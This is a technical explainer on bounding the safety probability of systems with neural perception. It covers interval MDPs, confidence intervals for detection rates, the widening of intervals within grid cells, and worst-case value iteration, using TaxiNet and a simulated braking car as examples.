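Intervals that start at zero can also cause problems for the algorithms. In the interval MDPs of Cleaveland and colleagues, a transition must either be impossible or have a positive lower bound, so that the set of possible transitions stays fixed. This rules out an interval such as 0 to 0.0034. According to *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026), some methods can handle intervals that include zero when checking whether a run reaches a given state. An analyst who knows that a transition exists can replace the zero with a tiny positive number. If there is no data for a state and action, every outcome gets the interval from 0 to 1.

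In a large model, the bounds for unseen outcomes add up. If a state had a hundred outputs that never appeared in the data, each with an upper bound of 0.0034, the worst case could give them a total probability of 0.34. Grouping these outputs avoids this, because the group also has a count of zero and needs only one bound. *DARSY* does something similar for transitions between cells. It uses a small first batch of samples to pick out the likely next cells. It then uses a separate second batch to compute intervals for these cells, plus one interval for landing anywhere else, which it treats as failure. The batches have to be independent, because choosing the groups from the same counts used to bound them would undermine the stated confidence.

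### A confidence interval for TaxiNet's safety

An analyst may want an interval for the final safety probability rather than for each entry. *FACT* (Calinescu, Johnson and Paterson, 2016) presented a model checker that uses counts of observed transitions to compute such intervals for Markov chains with unknown transition probabilities. Păsăreanu and colleagues applied it to TaxiNet.

FACT works in two stages. It first replaces each unknown probability with a symbol and derives a formula for the probability of the property. In the two-step path to the heading limit described earlier, for example, the main term is

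P(centre | centre) × P(left | straight) × P(centre | right) × P(left | right),

where the first and third factors come from the position table and the others from the heading table. The full formula adds up such terms for every path. In the second stage, FACT uses the counts to compute intervals for all the symbols at once, then searches within them for the lowest and highest values of the formula. With an error level of 0.05, the resulting range should contain the true probability for at least 95% of datasets, provided the model's structure is right.

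Păsăreanu and colleagues ran FACT at confidence levels from 95% to 99%. The version of TaxiNet with the run-time guard had narrower intervals. However, within a two-hour limit, the analysis got no further than a horizon of N = 4, which allows three control steps. Both stages of FACT take a lot of computation, because the symbolic analysis can involve very large numbers of states and the search for the extreme values is a hard optimisation problem. PRISM uses neither stage, because it works with fixed numbers.

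Even N = 4 was possible only without the transitions that had no observations. Nine of the 34 entries are zero, and removing them cuts the number of free symbols from 26 to 17. In one comparison, FACT took 141 seconds with the unobserved transitions and 6 seconds without them. With them, it produced no results beyond N = 3 for the heading limit and none at all for the probability of leaving the taxiway.

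Păsăreanu and colleagues justified the omission by showing that it made very little difference to the heading result at N = 3. That horizon covers two control steps from the centre line, which is too short for the aircraft to reach an outermost cell and then receive a command there. The omission could matter more in the far-left cell. An aircraft heading straight there will leave the taxiway if TaxiNet places it on the right and estimates its heading correctly, because the controller then turns left. TaxiNet made that position error on none of the 398 images, which gives an upper bound of 0.018 on the error's probability after the correction for 34 entries. At that rate, the probability of leaving the taxiway on the next step would be about 0.02, compared with 0.008 in the published model.

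The intervals from FACT therefore hold only if the nine omitted transitions are impossible, which Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest trying to prove by analysing the network. The intervals for the probability that the guarded system aborts, which is around one in a million, did not always widen as the confidence level rose. The researchers suspect that the optimisation software could not handle such small numbers.

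### Getting more from the same images

Meggendorfer and colleagues looked for ways to estimate transition probabilities from fewer samples. The standard method divides α equally among all transitions and applies Hoeffding's inequality to each. On a set of benchmark MDPs, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with the Clopper–Pearson interval reduced the number of samples by an average factor of 1.28. A Wilson interval, corrected to restore its coverage, reduced it by an average factor of 1.29, but Clopper–Pearson gives narrower intervals when the observed frequency is close to 0 or 1.

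Using the structure of the model also reduced the number of samples needed. If a state has only two outcomes, one interval determines the other, so the braking car's detector needs only one interval per cell. Separate rows of a table may also be independent, which allows a slightly larger error budget per row than the union bound does. For a table with 15 independent rows, the budget per row rises from 0.00333 to 0.00341, which saved about 1% of the samples on the benchmarks. Together, all such improvements reduced the number of samples by an average factor of 1.75.

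The savings were much larger when the analyst had only one question, because many transition probabilities do not affect the answer. In a model of a protocol for assigning network addresses, 455 samples gave the precision that the standard method reached with 61,140. The smallest improvement among the nine questions was about twofold. A modest saving of this kind is possible for TaxiNet because its controller treats "left" and "far left" alike, and "right" and "far right" alike. Merging those columns would leave 24 entries instead of 34 without changing any command.

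All these intervals assume that the analyst fixes the number of images in advance. A team that keeps collecting images until its interval is narrow enough has several chances to get a misleading result. In *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026), Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues show that most earlier methods for learning MDPs from repeated sampling made this mistake, which invalidates their proofs. For some error levels and true probabilities, an analyst who keeps adding data and recomputing a standard interval without limit is certain to get one that excludes the true probability at some point.

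One repair is to plan the checks beforehand and divide α among them. Kueffner and colleagues prefer confidence sequences, which are intervals or regions that hold at every sample size at once. Their best method tests each candidate distribution q for a row of the table by computing

Mₜ(q) = ∏ (predicted probability of output i) / (probability of output i under q),

where the product runs over the first t images and each prediction uses only the images before it. If q is the true distribution, the chance that Mₜ(q) ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Rejecting every q that reaches this threshold leaves a region that contains the truth at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, so the team may stop whenever it likes. The test also treats the row as a whole, so the union bound has to cover only the rows and not every entry. Over their benchmarks, the new methods needed on average about a fiftieth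 of the samples that the previous sound method did.

### Bayesian intervals

A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what the analyst believes about the error rates before seeing the data. For a row of counts, the usual prior is a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the update rule, which adds each count to the matching parameter of the prior. A uniform prior has parameters (1, 1, 1). TaxiNet's counts for an aircraft heading left are 91 "straight", 2,010 "left" and 0 "right", so the updated parameters are (92, 2011, 1).

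The most probable value for "right" is still exactly zero, so a Bayesian point estimate can hide an unseen error just as a frequency does. The whole distribution is more informative, putting the rate below 0.0018 with probability 97.5%, almost the same as the uncorrected Clopper–Pearson bound. But the agreement depends on the prior. With the same images, the figure falls to 0.0012 if the error is treated as a yes-or-no event with the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight on rates near 0 and 1.

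A Bayesian 95% interval contains the error rate with probability 95%, given the images and the prior. The Clopper–Pearson method guarantees that, over repeated datasets, at least 95% of its intervals contain the true error rate. This holds for every possible error rate, including those the prior makes unlikely. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid Bayesian intervals because they see no way to justify a prior for a general unknown system, though they accept them where the prior is known. An engineer with records from an earlier version of a detector might be able to justify a prior, but a regulator would then have to accept the prior as well as the data.

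## What happens when many positions are lumped into one cell?

An interval computed from labelled images covers the average error rate over the positions in a cell. A real car may be at the worst of those positions. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) test their method on an artificial detector whose success rate falls with the distance x to the obstacle, in metres:

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(0.1(x − 35))).

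This detector finds the obstacle in 62% of images from 30 metres, 50% from 35 metres and 38% from 40 metres. Images spread evenly over a cell from 30 to 40 metres give an average of 50%. If the car's last chance to stop in time comes at 39 metres, the detector has a 40% probability of finding the obstacle at that distance. Collecting more images from the cell only narrows the interval around 50%.

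The gap can be even wider when the outputs are also cells, as in the TaxiNet tables, because near a boundary even a small error can put the estimate in the next cell. If TaxiNet's position errors followed a normal distribution around zero with the published average size of 1.185 metres, the probability of estimating "right" would rise from about 0.02 at the left edge of the centre cell to about 0.48 at its right edge. The published table has a single entry of 0.148 for the whole cell. Narrower cells would not help much until they were narrower than a typical error, because an aircraft on a boundary is about equally likely to get an estimate on either side of it. The braking car's detector is an easier case because "obstacle" and "no obstacle" do not depend on where the analyst draws the cell boundaries.

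### Every cell the car can reach

Lumping also affects the controller and the dynamics, which the analyst knows exactly. For example, suppose a cell covers distances from 30 to 35 metres and speeds from 10 to 12 metres per second. In a time step of a tenth of a second, the car covers between 1 and 1.2 metres, so its next distance is between 28.8 and 34 metres. If it brakes lightly and loses 0.2 metres per second, its next speed is between 9.8 and 11.8 metres per second. These ranges overlap two distance cells and two speed cells, so the model keeps all four combinations as open choices. If the car does not brake, its speed stays the same and there are only two possible successor cells.

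The braking command can also differ within a cell. The time to collision in this cell ranges from 30/12 = 2.5 seconds to 35/10 = 3.5 seconds. If the threshold is three seconds, some cars in the cell are below it and others are above it, so the model must allow both commands.

These choices include every real move, but also moves that no car could make. A lightly braking car needs up to ten steps to leave its speed cell, and the model does not track how many steps it has spent there. A scheduler can therefore pick "same speed cell" every time, so that the car brakes until it reaches the obstacle but never slows down. This makes the minimum safety probability zero, even with a perfect detector. If each speed cell spans exactly the speed lost in one step, this cannot happen, because every braking step moves the car down one cell. Covering speeds up to 20 metres per second would then take 100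 speed cells instead of ten.

### Widening the interval

To model perception, Cleaveland and colleagues first divide the state space into cells with either equal widths or equal numbers of images. They found that this choice made little or no difference. The perception cells need not match the cells used for the dynamics. Where a dynamics cell straddles two perception cells, the model allows either perception cell's detection probabilities.

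They then compute a Clopper–Pearson interval [L, U] for the detection probability in each cell. They allow each of the |S| intervals an error probability of α/|S|, so that all of them hold together with confidence 1 − α.

The last step allows for variation within the cell. Cleaveland and colleagues fit a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that turns the state into an estimated detection probability LR(x), to the whole dataset at once. For each cell s they measure how much this curve changes,

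δₛ = (maximum of LR over s) − (minimum of LR over s),

and widen the interval to [L − δₛ, U + δₛ]. The fitted curve is a surrogate, and the method uses only its rise or fall across a cell. The level of the detection probability still comes from the counts.

Suppose the artificial detector finds the obstacle in 562 of 1,000 images from the cell between 30 and 35 metres, and there are ten such cells. With α = 0.05, the interval for this cell runs from about 0.52 to 0.61. It contains the average, 0.56, but leaves out both ends of the true range, 0.50 to 0.62. The curve changes by 0.12 across the cell, so the widened interval runs from about 0.39 to 0.73 and contains the whole range.

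The proof that widening works is short. Let m and M be the lowest and highest true detection probabilities in the cell, and let p̄ be the average over the positions from which the images came. An average lies between the extremes, so m ≤ p̄ ≤ M. Assume that δ ≥ M − m. Whenever [L, U] contains p̄, which happens with probability at least 1 − α/|S|,

L − δ ≤ p̄ − (M − m) ≤ M − (M − m) = m,

U + δ ≥ p̄ + (M − m) ≥ m + (M − m) = M.

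The widened interval therefore contains the detection probability at every position in the cell. By the union bound, this holds for all cells at once with probability at least 1 − α. Cleaveland and colleagues combine this result with a conservative model of the controller and dynamics to bound the probability that the whole system is safe.

The proof holds however the images are spread over the cell, because their average detection probability always lies between m and M. This means δ has to cover the case in which nearly all the images come from one end of the cell. If the images are spread evenly and the detection probability changes almost linearly across the cell, the average is in the middle of the range, and widening by half of δ would be enough.

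### Does the fitted curve change as much as the real one?

Cleaveland and colleagues assume that δ ≥ M − m; everything else in that proof follows from the data. They explain that, in practice, this assumption means the true detection probabilities follow the fitted type of curve for some setting of its parameters.

The inequality can fail even when the true curve is logistic, because a curve fitted to a finite sample is sometimes slightly flatter than the true one, which leaves δ just short of M − m. The error budget α covers the counts in the cells but not errors in the fit. A small shortfall usually does no harm, because the widening is about twice what it needs to be when the images are evenly spread.

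A curve of the wrong shape is a more serious problem. A logistic curve in one variable can only rise or only fall, so it cannot represent a local dip. Suppose a detector succeeds in 95% of images between 10 and 20 metres, except from 14 to 16 metres, where glare lowers the rate to 55%. The average over the cell is 0.87. If the fitted curve changes by 0.06 across the cell, then even with unlimited data the widened interval runs only from 0.81 to 0.93, far above the true rate of 0.55 between 14 and 16 metres. If the cells were two metres wide, the dip would fill its own cell and show up in the counts. Smaller cells make the result depend less on the shape of the curve.

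If the averages in two neighbouring cells differ by much more than the curve allows, the curve is too flat there. But no dataset can rule out a dip narrower than the gaps between the images, so the analysis must always assume some smoothness.

The weaker assumption that detection never gets harder as the car approaches would sometimes be enough. Every position in the next cell farther away is then at least as hard as any position in the current cell, so a lower bound on the farther cell's average detection probability also holds everywhere in the current cell. Likewise, an upper bound on the next closer cell's average holds everywhere in the current cell. For the artificial detector with five-metre cells and plentiful data, this gives a range from 0.44 to 0.68 for the cell between 30 and 35 metres, the same as widening by the exact logistic curve. The glare example would violate this assumption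 too.

Cleaveland and colleagues do not take the detection probabilities from the fitted curve and its confidence band because, when they tried this, the band covered the true probabilities less often than it should. The band reflects uncertainty about which logistic curve fits best, so with plenty of data it becomes very narrow, whether or not any logistic curve fits well.

### An artificial detector

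The first of two experiments replaces the neural network with a weighted coin that follows the curve p(x) given above, so the detection probabilities are known exactly. The car starts 50 metres from the obstacle at 20 metres per second and must stay more than five metres away from it. Cleaveland and colleagues varied the width of the model's cells and computed a lower and an upper bound on the safety probability for each width.

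The full method's range contained the true safety probability at every cell width. Without the widening step, the range contained it only for very small cells. A model that used the observed frequencies as exact probabilities behaved similarly but gave narrower ranges. It still gave ranges rather than single numbers because the dynamics leave some choices open. The logistic regression's confidence band gave nearly the same results as the true probabilities, as expected, since the coin follows a logistic curve.

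Cleaveland and colleagues also tried multiplying δ by 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1. The range grew with the factor, and at 0.7 it still contained the true value. This fits the reasoning above that a factor of about one half should be enough when the curve is smooth and the images are evenly spread. A team could use a factor below 1 to get a tighter result, but the proof would no longer apply.

### YOLO11 in a driving simulator

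The second experiment uses a real network, a version of the object detector YOLO11, in the driving simulator CARLA, with a red Toyota Prius as the obstacle. The researchers also presented this study at a conference in September 2025 as *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Model Checking*.

To collect perception data, Cleaveland and colleagues drove the car towards the obstacle 500 times from about 210 metres away, at a constant six metres per second, and obtained 181,000 labelled frames. They then made another 500 runs with the braking controller on, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second. The car crashed in 330 of them. With 95% confidence, the true probability of a collision is therefore between 0.62 and 0.70, and the probability of safety is between 0.30 and 0.38.

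| Source of the detection probabilities | Artificial detector | YOLO11 in CARLA |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | Missed the true safety probability except in small cells | Missed it at every cell width |
| Confidence intervals, no widening | Missed it except in very small cells | Missed it except in small cells |
| Confidence band of the logistic curve | Almost the same as with the true probabilities | Missed it in small cells |
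| Confidence intervals with widening | Contained it at every width | Contained it at every width |

The models in the first two rows differ only in whether they allow for sampling error. In small CARLA cells, allowing for it with a confidence interval was enough for the range to contain the true value. In larger cells, the widening was also necessary.

The logistic band's failure indicates that no logistic curve closely describes YOLO11's detection rate, although Cleaveland and colleagues explain their central assumption by saying that detection rates belong to the logistic family. The widened intervals can still be valid, because the proof depends only on the size of the change across each cell, not on the curve's values being right. The band failed in small cells because a slightly wrong curve varies too little there to cover its error, whereas in large cells it rises or falls enough to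 do so.

Bounds can pass the test of containing the true value without being useful, since a range from 0 to 1 would always pass. Cleaveland and colleagues describe their bounds for wide cells as quite conservative. Neither study shows the method certifying a safe car, because the car in CARLA crashes in two runs out of three. The experiments support the claim that the bounds are true, but they don't show how useful the bounds would be for a car that has to avoid 99% of collisions.

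All 181,000 frames come from a car travelling at six metres per second, whereas the braking runs start at 20, so the model assumes that detection depends only on distance. Speed could matter on a real road, for example because the camera produces more blurred images when the car is moving fast or pitches downwards when it brakes. Each run also contributes around nine successive frames to a five-metre cell, and these are not the independent samples that a Clopper–Pearson interval requires.

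### How wide should a cell be?

Wide cells hold more images, which shortens the confidence interval, but the detection probability changes more across them, which increases the widening. Suppose that a team has 900 independent images for every metre of a 200-metre approach, or 180,000 in total, and that the artificial detector's curve is the true one. Around 35 metres, where the curve is steepest, the interval extends this far on either side of the observed frequency:

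| Cell width | Images per cell | Margin for sampling error | Widening | Total margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 450 | 0.090 | 0.013 | 0.103 |
| 1 m | 900 | 0.061 | 0.025 | 0.086 |
| 2 m | 1,800 | 0.041 | 0.050 | 0.091 |
| 5 m | 4,500 | 0.024 | 0.124 | 0.148 |
| 10 m | 9,000 | 0.016 | 0.245 | 0.261 |

(The figures are for 95% confidence in all the cells together.)

The best cell width, w, is about 1.1 metres. The sampling margin is roughly c/√w and the widening is Kw, where K is the steepness of the curve, so their sum is smallest when w = (c/2K)^(2/3). Here c is 0.061 and K is 0.025 per metre.

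Because of this trade-off, adding images shrinks the margin more slowly than it would for a single error rate. Halving the total margin takes about eight times as many images instead of four times as many, because each cell must be half as wide and still contain four times as many images as before.

Wider cells are better on flatter parts of the curve. Between five and ten metres, the artificial detector's success rate changes by only 0.03, so a five-metre cell loses little precision there. Using one cell width for the whole grid is a compromise between the steep and flat parts. Small cells are also better for modelling the dynamics, for the reasons given above, but large cells leave the model checker fewer states to analyse.

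### More state variables

The braking car's detector depends on one variable in these experiments. A detection rate that also depended on speed, on the angle of the road or on the obstacle's sideways position would need cells in every combination of these variables. With 50 cells along each axis, the numbers grow as follows:

| State variables | Cells | Labelled images | Numbers in a full transition table, per action |
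|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 76,000 | 5,000 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 5.8 million | 12.5 million |
| 3 | 125,000 | 390 million | 31 billion |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 24 billion | 78 trillion |

The third column gives the number of images needed, by Hoeffding's inequality, to get intervals at most 0.1 wide before widening, with 95% confidence overall. The last column counts a lower and an upper bound for every pair of cells. If the analyst knows the dynamics, the analyst can exclude most of those pairs, because a car can reach only a few nearby cells in one step. No similar shortcut reduces the number of images, because the detector may behave differently in each cell.

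More variables also make precision harder to improve. Halving the total margin takes about eight times as many images with one variable, 16 times as many with two and 64 times as many with four. This is a strong reason to keep perception cells separate from dynamics cells, as Cleaveland and colleagues do. If light and distance affect detection but speed does not, the perception cells don't need to include speed.

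### A known limit on the rate of change

A Lipschitz bound could replace the fitted curve. It is a constant K such that the detection probabilities at any two positions differ by at most K times the distance between them. The widening for a cell of width w is then at most Kw, with no further assumption about the curve's shape. If the images are spread evenly across the cell, Kw/2 is enough, because the images are then, on average, half a cell width from either edge.

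For the artificial detector, the smallest valid K is 0.025 per metre. In a five-metre cell around 35 metres, Kw is 0.125, almost exactly the true change. Kw is also 0.125 between five and ten metres, where the true change is only about a quarter of that. A single limit for the whole road is therefore more conservative than a good fitted curve, but if the limit is correct, it accounts for every dip.

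The difficulty is knowing K. *DARSY*, a software tool for systems with unknown dynamics, requires a constant of this kind and lists several ways to get one. An expert may know it, or an analyst may derive it from the worst case of a model with unknown parameters. Statistical estimates are also possible but require a prior or further assumptions about smoothness. Mass, engine power and friction limit how quickly a vehicle's motion can change, but no physical law limits how far a network's detection rate can fall when the car moves forward a metre.

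*DARSY* applies its bound to the dynamics. For every cell and action, the tool runs a simulator many times from the centre of the cell. If two starting states are a distance r apart and receive the same action and the same random disturbance, their next states are at most L × r apart, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The tool therefore draws a region around each simulated result, large enough to contain the next state of every other starting point in the cell. It then computes a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of reaching a target cell, using the number of regions wholly inside the target for the lower end and the number that touch it for the upper end. The interval is valid for every starting position in the cell, without a separate widening step.

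With one-metre cells and L = 1, each region is as wide as a cell. A simulated car that lands at 7.3 metres has a region from 6.8 to 7.8 metres, which overlaps two cells without lying wholly inside either. Nearly all the lower bounds are then zero, and the worst case can shift probability freely between neighbouring cells. A second layer of intervals, for blocks of several cells, limits this shifting. With blocks of three cells, about two thirds of the regions lie wholly inside a block. On a one-dimensional temperature benchmark with 100,000 samples for each cell and action, the second layer raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0 to 0.738. On most of the other benchmarks, it changed that probability by a few percentage points or less.

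The tool's two batches of samples also keep the transition table small, because the only possible successors are cells that overlap a box around the first batch's results and their regions. On a pendulum benchmark with about 40,000 cells and three actions, a full table would have 4.8 billion transitions. *DARSY* kept 5.2 million, about 43 for each cell and action.

Simulators make such methods practical. In the tool's mountain-car benchmark, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. With 1,000 samples for each cell and action, the guaranteed probability of success was 0.055. It rose to 0.770 with 10,000 samples and 0.974 with 100,000, although the car succeeded in all 1,000 test simulations in each case. The 0.974 guarantee required about 75 billion simulated transitions, which a laptop generated and counted in 17 minutes. A perception model built in the same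 way would need a labelled image for every sample, and the analyst would have to be able to place the camera in any state.

### Splitting the table by coordinate

*Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* shrinks the transition table further. Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues assume that an independent disturbance acts on each coordinate of the next state, so the probability of landing in a cell is the product of one probability per coordinate. They project the region around each sampled result onto each axis and count along each axis separately.

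With κ cells per axis, n state variables and |A| actions, a full table holds 2κ²ⁿ|A| numbers, while the factored one holds 2nκⁿ⁺¹|A|. For four variables with 50 cells each, factoring cuts the count per action from 78 trillion to 2.5 billion. Fewer intervals also leave a larger error budget for each. More importantly, the lower bounds improve because a region has to fit inside a cell along only one axis at a time.

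For a model of a vehicle moving in the plane, with three state variables, the guaranteed probability of reaching the goal rose from 0.09% to 26.8% with 1,000 samples for each cell and action, and from 86.1% to 92.2% with 25,000. For a robot with four state variables, the full table would have taken 80 gigabytes, too much for the computer's memory. The factored table took 3.4 gigabytes and gave a guarantee of 86.8% with 25,000 samples. Factoring shortens the rows but does not reduce their number, so the table still has a row for each of the robot's 810,000 cells.

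The independence assumption would hold for the braking car, because its present distance and speed fix its next distance exactly and only its next speed is random. It would fail for the taxiing aircraft, because a single steering command changes both position and heading. In the TaxiNet model, an aircraft that is centred and straight ends its first step in the right-hand cell, facing right, with probability 0.266. Each of these two outcomes also has probability 0.266 on its own, so treating them as independent would give a joint probability of about 0.07. A factored model with intervals close to the separate probabilities would therefore exclude the aircraft's actual behaviour.

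Păsăreanu and colleagues in effect factored the perception table by using separate tables for position and heading. A factored table with a row for each of the 15 true states would have 15 × (5 + 3) = 120 entries, compared with 225 for the joint table and 34 for theirs. If a detector has only two outputs, a single number already determines each row, so the row cannot be factored further.

### Keeping only the worst successor

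Open choices also slow the model checker. In *Monotonic Safety for Scalable and Data-Efficient Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, Cleaveland, Ruchkin and colleagues (2021) name them as the main reason probabilistic model checking of such systems is hard to scale. Analysts add these choices to make their models provably conservative, but the number of combinations grows with every cell that has several successors.

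Their remedy is to assume monotonic safety, meaning that some states are known to be at least as safe as others. For the braking car, the natural assumption is that a greater distance or a lower speed never lowers the probability of avoiding a collision. If a cell has four possible successors, the model can then keep the one with the shortest distance and highest speed and drop the other three. The result is still a lower bound on that probability, because the car's actual next state is at least as safe as some state in the remaining cell. With a fixed controller and exact detection probabilities, this turns the MDP into an ordinary Markov chain, which is faster to check and can also be simulated directly.

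The smaller model does not make the car's motion more realistic, because the successors it keeps are the ones that permit the impossible moves.

The assumption that a slower car is safer can be false. A detector might work well at long range but often fail within ten metres, where the obstacle fills the frame. The braking rule depends on the time to collision, so a slow car starts to brake closer to the obstacle than a fast one does. The fast car might brake while the detector still works, but the slow car might not need to brake until it is within ten metres. The slow car could then be less safe than the fast one, and a model that had dropped it could report too high a probability of safety.

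## How is the worst case computed, and why does it hold for the real system?

Given the cells, the open choices and the intervals, the model checker computes the lowest safety probability they allow. It uses robust value iteration, which works backwards from the end of the run instead of trying every possibility. Trying them all would be impossible because each interval contains infinitely many values and the scheduler may pick a new one at every step.

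Let Vₖ(s) be the lowest probability of staying safe for the next k steps from cell s. With no steps left, V₀(s) is 1 for a safe cell and 0 for an unsafe one. Unsafe cells keep the value 0, and for a safe cell

Vₖ₊₁(s) = min over a of [ min over μ in P(s, a) of Σ μ(s′) Vₖ(s′) ].

Here a is one of the open choices, P(s, a) is the set of all distributions that fit the intervals, and the sum runs over the possible next cells s′. This version suits a car with a fixed controller. *DARSY*, which also designs the controller, takes the maximum over the robot's actions and keeps the minimum over the distributions.

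### Two steps by hand

Suppose that the detection probability in a cell lies between 0.7 and 0.9, and that the safety value is 0.99 after a detection and 0.6 after a miss. A miss is the worse outcome, so the worst case makes it as likely as the interval allows:

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.873.

The midpoint of the interval, 0.8, would give 0.912. If a detection were the more dangerous outcome, for instance because it made the car stop on a motorway, the worst case would use the upper end of the interval, 0.9.

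One time step earlier, let the car be in a cell with the same interval, where a detection again leads to a value of 0.99 and a miss leads to the cell just analysed:

0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.873 = 0.955.

Using the midpoint both times gives 0.974. The gap between the two results has halved, from 0.04 to 0.02, but the ratio of worst-case risk to midpoint risk has grown from 1.4 after one step to 1.8 after two, because the worst case raises the probability of both misses.

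With more than two successors, the algorithm first assigns each one its lower-bound probability. It then distributes the remaining probability in order of value, starting with the worst successor and raising each to its upper bound until none is left to distribute.

| Next cell | Safety value | Interval | Worst-case probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.10 to 0.40 | 0.30 |
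| C | 0.99 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.50 |

The lower bounds use up 0.65. Of the remaining 0.35, 0.15 goes to cell A and 0.20 to cell B, which gives a value of 0.885. No allowed distribution gives a lower value, because that would require moving probability from a better cell to a worse one, and A is already at its upper bound and C at its lower bound.

*Model Reduction Techniques for Computing Approximately Optimal Solutions for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) calls this procedure interval value iteration. The true ranking of the cells is unknown at the start, so the algorithm re-ranks them by their current values in every round. Sorting takes little computation compared with listing the extreme distributions at the corners of the allowed set. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) points out that the number of corners can grow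 exponentially. With 21 successors, each with a probability between 1/42 and 3/42, there are almost 3.9 million corners, but the greedy rule finds the worst one by sorting 21 numbers.

### From the model to the car

The recursion computes the worst case for the model. To apply the result to the real car, Cleaveland and colleagues use a satisfaction relation from earlier work on interval Markov chains. An ordinary MDP satisfies an interval MDP if matching states carry the same labels, such as "safe", and every action of the MDP has a counterpart whose intervals contain all of that action's transition probabilities. Each position of the real car matches the grid cell that contains it, so a cell can be labelled safe only if every position in it is safe. *DARSY* ensures this by placing grid lines along the edges of the labelled regions.

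For the braking car, the relation rests on three premises:

- Next-state inclusion: wherever the car is in its cell, the model allows the cell it moves to after a detection and the cell it moves to after a miss.
- Probability inclusion: the true detection probability p(x) lies within the cell's interval at every position x in the cell.
- Current-state dependence: p(x) is the probability of a detection at x whatever happened earlier in the run.

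Let Rₖ(x) be the real car's probability of staying safe for the next k steps from x. The claim is that Vₖ(s) ≤ Rₖ(x) for every x in s. With no steps left, this holds because a cell has value 1 only if all its positions are safe.

Now assume that the claim holds for k steps, and take a position x in a safe cell s. A detection takes the car to x₁ and a miss takes it to x₀, so

Rₖ₊₁(x) = p(x) Rₖ(x₁) + (1 − p(x)) Rₖ(x₀).

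This equation requires the probability of a detection to depend only on the current state. Otherwise, earlier misses could affect the probability of a detection at x, and the miss that brought the car to x₀ could affect its prospects from there.

Let D be the lowest value Vₖ among the cells that the model allows after a detection, and M the lowest among those it allows after a miss. By next-state inclusion, the cell containing x₁ is one of those allowed after a detection, so Rₖ(x₁) ≥ D. In the same way, Rₖ(x₀) ≥ M. Therefore

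Rₖ₊₁(x) ≥ p(x) D + (1 − p(x)) M.

By probability inclusion, p(x) is one of the values the model minimises over, so the right-hand side is at least Vₖ₊₁(s). The claim therefore holds for k + 1 steps, and by induction for every horizon. Cleaveland and colleagues prove the one-step inclusion and leave the induction implicit.

With probability at least 1 − α over the data, all the intervals are correct, and the bound then holds for every horizon and every starting cell. The confidence level therefore does not fall as runs get longer, and an analyst can check any number of properties on the same model without dividing α among them.

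The proof does, and must, allow the detection probability to differ each time the car is in the same cell, because a car may spend several steps there and get a clearer view at each. *Qualitative reachability for open interval Markov chains* contrasts this interpretation of the intervals with another, in which each transition has a single unknown probability for the whole run. The fixed interpretation would exclude a car whose detection rate changes as it crosses a cell.

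Published models do not always establish the premises. Peper and colleagues studied a mountain car, like the one in *DARSY*'s benchmarks, with a neural controller that has three commands. Their algorithm works out the possible next cells from the corners of each cell and of each range of estimates. The controller could choose a command in the middle of a range that it chooses at none of the corners, and the model might then lack a real successor. Their intervals raise two further problems:

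- The algorithm computes them only for estimates that occurred in the data for a cell, so it has none for an unseen error.
- It divides α among the estimates in one cell but not among the cells, which gives 95% confidence in each row of the table and less in the whole table.

Peper and colleagues found that the model covered all the trajectories they tested. This suggests that it misses few common behaviours, but their theorem assumes that it misses none.

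### Joining two models

Cleaveland and colleagues build the perception model separately from the model of the controller and dynamics, then join them by parallel composition. The perception model gives the probability interval for each output in each cell. The other model contains no probabilities and lists, for each output, the cells that the car may reach. The two models synchronise on the output, so when the perception model produces "obstacle", the other model must take a transition for "obstacle".

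The interval for a joint transition is the perception interval multiplied by the transition's probability in the model of the car. That probability is either 0 or 1, so a possible transition keeps the perception interval unchanged. The bound still holds when the two models are combined because the induction relies on the car model containing the real next states and the perception intervals containing the real probabilities. A team that retrains its detector can replace the intervals and keep the car model.

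Combining the two models makes the analysis more conservative because they share the car's cell but not its position within that cell. In the cell from 30 to 35 metres, the artificial detector described earlier succeeds 50% of the time at the far edge and 62% at the near edge. Although no single position has both, the joint model can combine the 50% detection rate at the far edge with the motion from the near edge, which carries the car into the next, closer cell.

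If the dynamics are also random, multiplying the intervals loses more information. Suppose the road ahead is wet with probability 0.5, independently of the detector, and the detection probability is between 0.7 and 0.9. Composition gives an interval from 0.35 to 0.45 for a detection on a wet road and from 0.05 to 0.15 for a miss on a wet road, with the same intervals for a dry road. The scheduler can set both wet outcomes to their upper limits and both dry outcomes to their lower limits. The road is then wet with probability 0.6, even though the analyst knew the probability was exactly 0.5. The minimum is still a valid bound.

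The combined effect of these extra behaviours can be large. In a simulated navigation task, Peper and colleagues calculated that an agent would reach its waypoint safely with a probability between 0.58 and 1, but it succeeded in all 4,000 test runs under the same conditions. In a separate comparison, shrinking the cells raised the lower bound from 0.036 with cells one unit wide to 0.695 with cells of 0.75 units and 0.9998 with cells of half a unit.

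### Transitions that may not exist

Some algorithms need positive lower bounds for questions with no time limit. For example, a delivery robot might wait at a crossing until its network reports a clear road. If the network does so with probability at least 0.001 at every step, the robot is certain to cross eventually. If the lower bound is 0, the worst case is a network that never reports a clear road, and the probability of crossing drops from 1 to 0. With a limit of 100 steps, the difference is smaller, since the guaranteed probability of crossing is 0.095 with a lower bound of 0.001 and 0 with a lower bound of 0.

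Model checkers usually begin an unbounded analysis by using the graph of possible transitions, without their exact probabilities, to find which states can never reach the target and which are certain to. If a transition's probability had a lower bound of zero, the adversary could remove that transition, and conclusions drawn from the original graph might be false.

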